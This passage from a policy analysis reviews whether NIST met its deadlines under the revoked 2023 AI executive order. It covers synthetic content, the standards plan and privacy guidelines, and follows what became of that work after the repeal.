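NIST AI 100-4 is not the report that section 4.5(a) required, though the two probably share much of their content. *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, a NIST web page on the assignment, distinguishes the public draft from the Secretary of Commerce's report to the White House, which the draft would "inform". The two are easy to confuse because NIST organized AI 100-4 around the section's list of subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy think tank, described the April draft in its comments as a response to the instruction to develop the report.

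AI 100-4 may also have served as the guidance required by section 4.5(b), but it looks more like groundwork for that guidance. On its page about the order, NIST called it the agency's "first synthetic content guidance report", and it came out about a month before the guidance was due. However, section 4.5(b) called for guidance written in coordination with OMB, and NIST's summary of AI 100-4 mentions neither that section nor OMB. The summary instead follows the wording of 4.5(a), on existing tools and the potential for new standards. The document also does not specify which tools agencies should use.

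The distinction mattered because other steps depended on the guidance. Under the order, OMB had 180 days after the guidance was complete to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. The order also required the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider taking the guidance into account.

### The plan for global standards

Signed metadata is useful only if cameras, editing programs and websites support the same format, and standards bodies set such formats. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), or NIST AI 100-5, sets out which AI standards the world needs and how Americans could help develop them.

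A consensus standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Participants agree on it, and a recognized body approves it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. In the United States, private organizations lead most standards work, and the federal government is one participant among many.

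Standards are usually voluntary, but laws can give companies strong reasons to follow them. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows them can gain a legal presumption that it complies with the act. American companies selling in Europe therefore have an interest in those standards, but NIST pointed out that outsiders sometimes have limited access to the European process.

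NIST ranked topics by how much people need a standard, how urgent it is, how much international involvement would help and how mature the science is.

| NIST's ranking | Topics | Work still needed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready for standards | Terminology; testing and measurement; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; training data; incident response | Research on red-teaming protocols, watermarking, synthetic content detection and how organizations set their risk tolerance |
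| Needed, but requiring more science or maturity | Resource use of AI models; checks that products meet a standard; shared test datasets | Agreed ways to measure energy use; underlying standards for the checks and datasets to build on |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explaining and interpreting AI output; arranging how people and AI work together; comparing AI hardware | Evidence on which explanations are useful; measures of how well people and AI perform together; hardware benchmarks |

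The first category is less ready than its name suggests, because NIST included a topic if the science supported a standard on just one part of it. For digital content, metadata was the part that might be ready. NIST did not consider red-teaming protocols ready, though on the same day it released its draft on misuse risk, which included advice on red-teaming. The two positions are consistent, since voluntary guidelines can help build the experience that a standard needs, but NIST's view of the protocols suggests that its advice rested on unsettled methods.

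Timing the standards was particularly difficult. If experts write a standard before they understand the subject, it may be useless or harmful, but if they wait too long, the technology will have changed. NIST suggested publishing guidelines and technical reports first, which take less time but usually reflect a less thorough consensus. There was also a clear gap in measurement standards. By June 2024, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of its 33 projects in progress were about measurement.

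NIST recommended that agencies direct research towards the priority topics and give their experts time to work on standards. It proposed translating important documents, training participants from small companies and poorer countries, and holding a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many researchers know little about standards. Diplomats would seek shared principles with allies. NIST wanted countries to agree on one international standard where possible, instead of producing separate frameworks and then "crosswalks" that match one framework to another.

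NIST revised the plan after receiving 57 comments on the draft. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) submitted a coordinated response on behalf of the standards community.

NIST named lead agencies for the federal actions in its plan but set no budgets or numerical targets, which makes the plan's success hard to judge. NIST had asked in its request for information how it could tell whether its engagement was having an effect. It did not answer that question but called for more research on it. The omission is partly understandable, because NIST does not control the private organizations that write most standards, and most of those organizations do not track what their standards achieve.

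NIST promised in the plan to report to the President within 180 days on the priority actions taken. In an abstract of the plan, Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues (2024) instead described the next step as an implementation plan for the coming 180 days. An April 2025 edition (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only "minor editorial updates". The coordination between agencies that NIST recommended has continued, and NIST co-chairs the AI Standards Coordination Working Group, according to its slides from 2026. The plan had named this group as a way for agencies to share priorities.

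### Privacy, gene synthesis and tools for agencies

NIST released draft guidelines on evaluating differential privacy (SP 800-226) on December 11, 2023, and the final version in March 2025. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results. Its basic guarantee is Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], where D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is the method that produces the results, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including a person's data can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. A result with a 10% chance without that person's data could have at most about a 27% chance with it. Privacy loss adds up across releases, so two releases about the same people, each with ε = 1, together guarantee only ε = 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. An agency therefore needs to know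 the total ε across all releases before it relies on a claim of differential privacy.

On gene synthesis, NIST announced a two-year cooperative agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, on February 16, 2024, to develop safety tools that would help prevent the misuse of AI in synthetic biology. The order called for NIST to work with industry on specifications for screening, ways to manage databases of dangerous sequences, technical guides, and ways to check that suppliers screen properly. Suppliers could choose whether to use the results, but another part of the order gave them a commercial reason to screen by directing agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a separate White House screening framework.

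The section 10.1(d)(i) tools were meant to support minimum practices. The White House suggested that these include checking data quality, reducing discrimination, monitoring AI in use and letting people ask for a human to reconsider an adverse decision. Several of these practices draw on the AI RMF, so agencies could already use that framework for part of the work. In its 2026 slides, NIST said it was working closely with the council of federal chief AI officers and planned more guidance on using the AI RMF to carry out OMB's instructions.

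## Did NIST meet its deadlines, and what outlived the order?

NIST clearly met six of its twelve deadlines under the order. For two more, it had published only a draft by the due date. Public evidence does not show whether NIST met another three, and the last deadline fell two days after President Trump revoked the order. The revocation canceled NIST's unfinished duties but did not withdraw the guidance it had already written.

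The total is twelve because section 4.1(a) set one deadline for five separate tasks. Each verdict below depends on whether NIST had made something public by the due date, whether it was final, and whether it was what the order asked for. Where the order only told NIST to start something, starting on time counts as meeting the deadline.

| Assignment | Due | Delivered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
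| Generative AI companion, 4.1(a)(i)(A) | July 26, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Met |
| Secure software companion, 4.1(a)(i)(B) | July 26, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Met |
| Evaluation initiative, 4.1(a)(i)(C) | July 26, 2024 | Launched April 29, 2024 | Met, though with little focus on cybersecurity or biosecurity |
| Red-teaming guidelines, 4.1(a)(ii) | July 26, 2024 | Draft July 26, 2024; second draft January 15, 2025 | Draft only |
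| Help with testing environments, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | July 26, 2024 | Dioptra software, July 26, 2024 | Met |
| Gene-synthesis effort, 4.4(b)(ii) | April 27, 2024 | Agreement announced February 16, 2024 | Met ten weeks early |
| Synthetic content report, 4.5(a) | June 26, 2024 | By July 26, 2024, to the White House | Delivered, but possibly up to 30 days late |
| Synthetic content guidance, 4.5(b) | December 23, 2024 | Possibly November 20, 2024 (NIST AI 100-4) | Unclear whether this was the guidance required |
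| Differential privacy guidelines, 9(b) | October 29, 2024 | Draft December 11, 2023; final March 2025 | Draft on time, final version over four months late |
| Tools for federal agencies, 10.1(d)(i) | June 26, 2024 | No clearly matching document | Unclear |
| Global standards plan, 11(b)(i) | July 26, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Met |
| Report on the standards plan, 11(b)(ii) | January 22, 2025 | None public | Canceled by the repeal |

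### The doubtful cases

The most important shortfall is the red-teaming guidelines, which NIST published only as drafts. Developers were free to follow a draft, and a final version would also have been voluntary, but a draft is a poor basis for company policy. The January 2025 revision dropped the separate practice of setting an unacceptable level of risk, so a company that had adopted the July text would have lost one of the main elements of its policy within six months.

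The delay to the privacy guidelines did less harm, because agencies had a draft more than ten months before the deadline and NIST eventually finished them. In January 2025, though, NIST's page about the order still listed only the draft.

NIST submitted its report on synthetic content at most 30 days late, and possibly on time, since the White House announced on July 26 that NIST had already submitted it. AI 100-4, which came out 147 days after the report was due, is a separate public overview.

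Outsiders could easily miss the submission of the synthetic content report. *300 Days Since Biden's AI Executive Order*, published by Squire Patton Boggs lawyers in the National Law Review in September 2024, compared the order's requirements with agencies' actions. The only action it listed for that report was a White House call to action against image-based sexual abuse.

The same lawyers listed the drafts NIST had released in April 2024 as the tools to help federal agencies. Those drafts could help an agency manage AI risks, but NIST had written them for a much wider audience and had not designed them to help agencies apply OMB's minimum practices.

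### The White House's count

The Biden White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), a fact sheet issued on April 29, that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions on schedule. On July 26 it made the same claim about the 270-day actions in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Both claims relied on the agencies' own reports.

In July the White House counted the red-teaming task as complete, although it listed the guidelines on misuse as "released for public comment."

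The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), issued on the order's first anniversary, October 30, did not distinguish drafts from finished documents. It reported that more than one hundred actions had been completed on schedule. It credited NIST and the US AI Safety Institute with publishing frameworks on generative AI and dual-use foundation models, though the second was a draft. It also credited the Commerce Department with having developed the differential privacy guidelines, which had been due the day before and were still a draft.

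For NIST, the claim of a perfect record holds only if publishing a draft counts as completing the task. That reading is defensible for some duties in the order, but weak for a duty to "establish" or "create" guidelines.

### Stanford's independent tracker

Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, tracked the order with two other Stanford groups. For each requirement they recorded three statuses: one according to the White House, one according to the responsible agency, and one that outsiders could verify. For the third status they used these categories:

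- **Implemented:** there was enough public evidence of full implementation, apart from the White House's fact sheets.
- **In progress:** the agency had done only part of the work, the extent of its progress was unclear, or the task required continuing action.
- **Not verifiably implemented:** the researchers could not find conclusive evidence of full implementation.

An agency may still have privately done the work in the last category. For example, the order told the State Department to consider new criteria for a list of skills used in its rules for exchange visitors. The White House reported that the department had evaluated how to do this, but Stanford's researchers found no public evidence of it and marked the duty "not verifiably implemented", although considering something often leaves no public trace.

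The researchers also disagreed with the White House about the requirement that companies report on powerful models. The White House called it implemented in January 2024, but the researchers marked it "in progress", partly because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to report.

The tracker is of limited help in judging NIST because the researchers last updated its statuses on June 18, 2024, more than five weeks before the July deadline, and never rated the documents that NIST published that month. In the June update, they rated both parts of section 4.1(a) and the synthetic content report as in progress. They rated the gene-synthesis effort as implemented, though their explanation described it as "in the process of being fulfilled". After the repeal, they announced that they would stop updating the tracker.

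Their earlier decisions suggest how they would have graded those documents. They treated NIST's April drafts as progress towards the required guidance, but they accepted the Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud computing companies as full implementation because the order required only a proposal. By that reasoning, the two companion guides and the standards plan would have counted as implemented in July, while the draft on misuse would have remained in progress.

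### Whether 270 days was too short

The trade associations that asked NIST for more time in January 2024 had good reason to, especially on red-teaming. NIST did not include red-teaming guidance among its April drafts, so the public first saw a full text on the day the guidelines were due, and NIST could only use comments on it after the deadline. NIST did not yet consider red-teaming protocols ready for a standard, and the order had given it no extra money for the work.

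The deadline was more reasonable for the other July documents. The generative AI and secure software guides extended existing NIST frameworks, and NIST had time to consult on drafts and revise them.

A later deadline might not have produced final red-teaming guidelines either, and better methods would probably have helped more. Almost six months after the deadline, the institute had produced only a second draft. In November 2026, NIST was still consulting on how to measure uplift, in the first draft of SP 2400-801.

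The timing of the repeal also favored a short deadline, because the order lasted 448 days. A 60-day extension, the length the associations had requested for comments, would have moved the July deadline to September 24, 2024, which NIST could still have met before the repeal. A 180-day extension would have moved it to January 22, 2025, two days after the repeal.

On balance, 270 days was enough to adapt existing frameworks but too short to write guidelines for red-teaming, which was still immature. The order would have been more realistic if it had asked for a draft of those guidelines by July and a final version later. Companies would also have known which text to use for their reports to the government.

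### What the repeal changed

When President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, NIST no longer had to submit the follow-up report on global standards, and the Commerce Department no longer had to update its guidance on synthetic content. The revocation also ended OMB's duty to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content, which OMB had to do by June 21, 2025, at the latest, according to Stanford HAI's calculation.

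The repeal also removed the presidential instruction that had tied company reporting to NIST's red-teaming guidance. By October 2024, according to the White House, developers had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. The department had proposed a rule in September to require such reports every quarter.

NIST could keep its voluntary guidance available without the order. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, a web page updated in March 2026, marks the order as rescinded but lists two older laws that support much of the same work. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risk and to support technical standards. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs it to set up testbeds and to publish cybersecurity tools and best practices for AI.

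NIST carried on with some of the work after the repeal, including the privacy guidelines and the standards plan.

A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, threatened the documents more directly. Signed on January 23, 2025, it called for a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order, to identify actions that conflicted with or hindered the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. NIST's summary of the new order mentions no documents withdrawn as a result.

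According to NIST, a fact sheet issued with the January 23 order cited a NIST plan on AI standards. This is weak evidence that the new administration approved of the 2024 plan, because President Trump had ordered an earlier standards plan from NIST in 2019 and the citation may refer to that one.

### The AI Action Plan's instructions

The new administration assigned NIST tasks in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. Several covered subjects from the revoked order, including the evaluation of AI models, secure design, biosecurity and synthetic media. The plan also recommended work on open models, the government's response to AI incidents and, in NIST's summary, ensuring that advanced AI "protects free speech and American values".

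The tasks listed in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, include publishing evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST was also to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a program that evaluates deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. That would extend the earlier work on synthetic content, with a focus on evidence in court.

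The plan's most direct instruction about NIST's existing guidance was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. By August 2026, more than a year later, NIST had started but not finished the changes. The online version of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress, with the 2023 text still available below it.

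The instruction names the AI RMF but not the Generative AI Profile, which would be harder to edit in the same way. NIST could delete a few references from the framework without changing how its four functions work. The Profile's twelve risks cover misinformation, environmental damage and harmful bias, so NIST would have to rewrite or remove whole categories of risk, along with the actions that depend on them.

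### The institute's new names

The US AI Safety Institute survived the repeal under other names. It had begun testing major models before release under agreements with two leading developers, and in October 2024 President Biden's national security memorandum made it the center of the government's testing of advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

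The first change signaled a shift in emphasis towards innovation and competition. The second probably reveals little about the center's mission, because it followed President Trump's September 2026 instruction on terminology. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) reported that the president thought AI had a branding problem. NIST's AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new name by September 30, the day after the instruction, and still linked to the AI RMF.

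The center still tests models and writes guidance, but the White House has taken a larger role in running it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

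The move could give the center's findings more influence over policy. It could also make its guidance look less independent.

### Who uses the guidance

Federal agencies started building on NIST's work while the order was in force. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security incorporated the AI RMF into its safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. That July, the State Department used the same framework as the basis for its guidance on AI and human rights. NIST still plans to help agencies apply the framework.

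Companies have also continued to use the documents. In March 2026, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matched the Generative AI Profile to a private catalog of security controls. Organizations that use the catalog can look up which of their existing controls correspond to NIST's advice.

IBM told the White House in 2025 that American diplomats should keep using the AI RMF to bring allies' AI policies closer to those of the United States. Schlenoff quoted the comment in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*, a presentation on NIST's AI programs. The quotation is limited evidence because it is favorable and was chosen for NIST's own slides, but it shows that at least one large company wanted the framework to survive the change of administration.

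It is harder to tell how many organizations follow the guidance in practice. The White House described the AI RMF as "widely adopted" in July 2024 but gave no figures. A company can also cite the framework in its policies but carry out few of the recommended actions, and NIST has no power to inspect the company.
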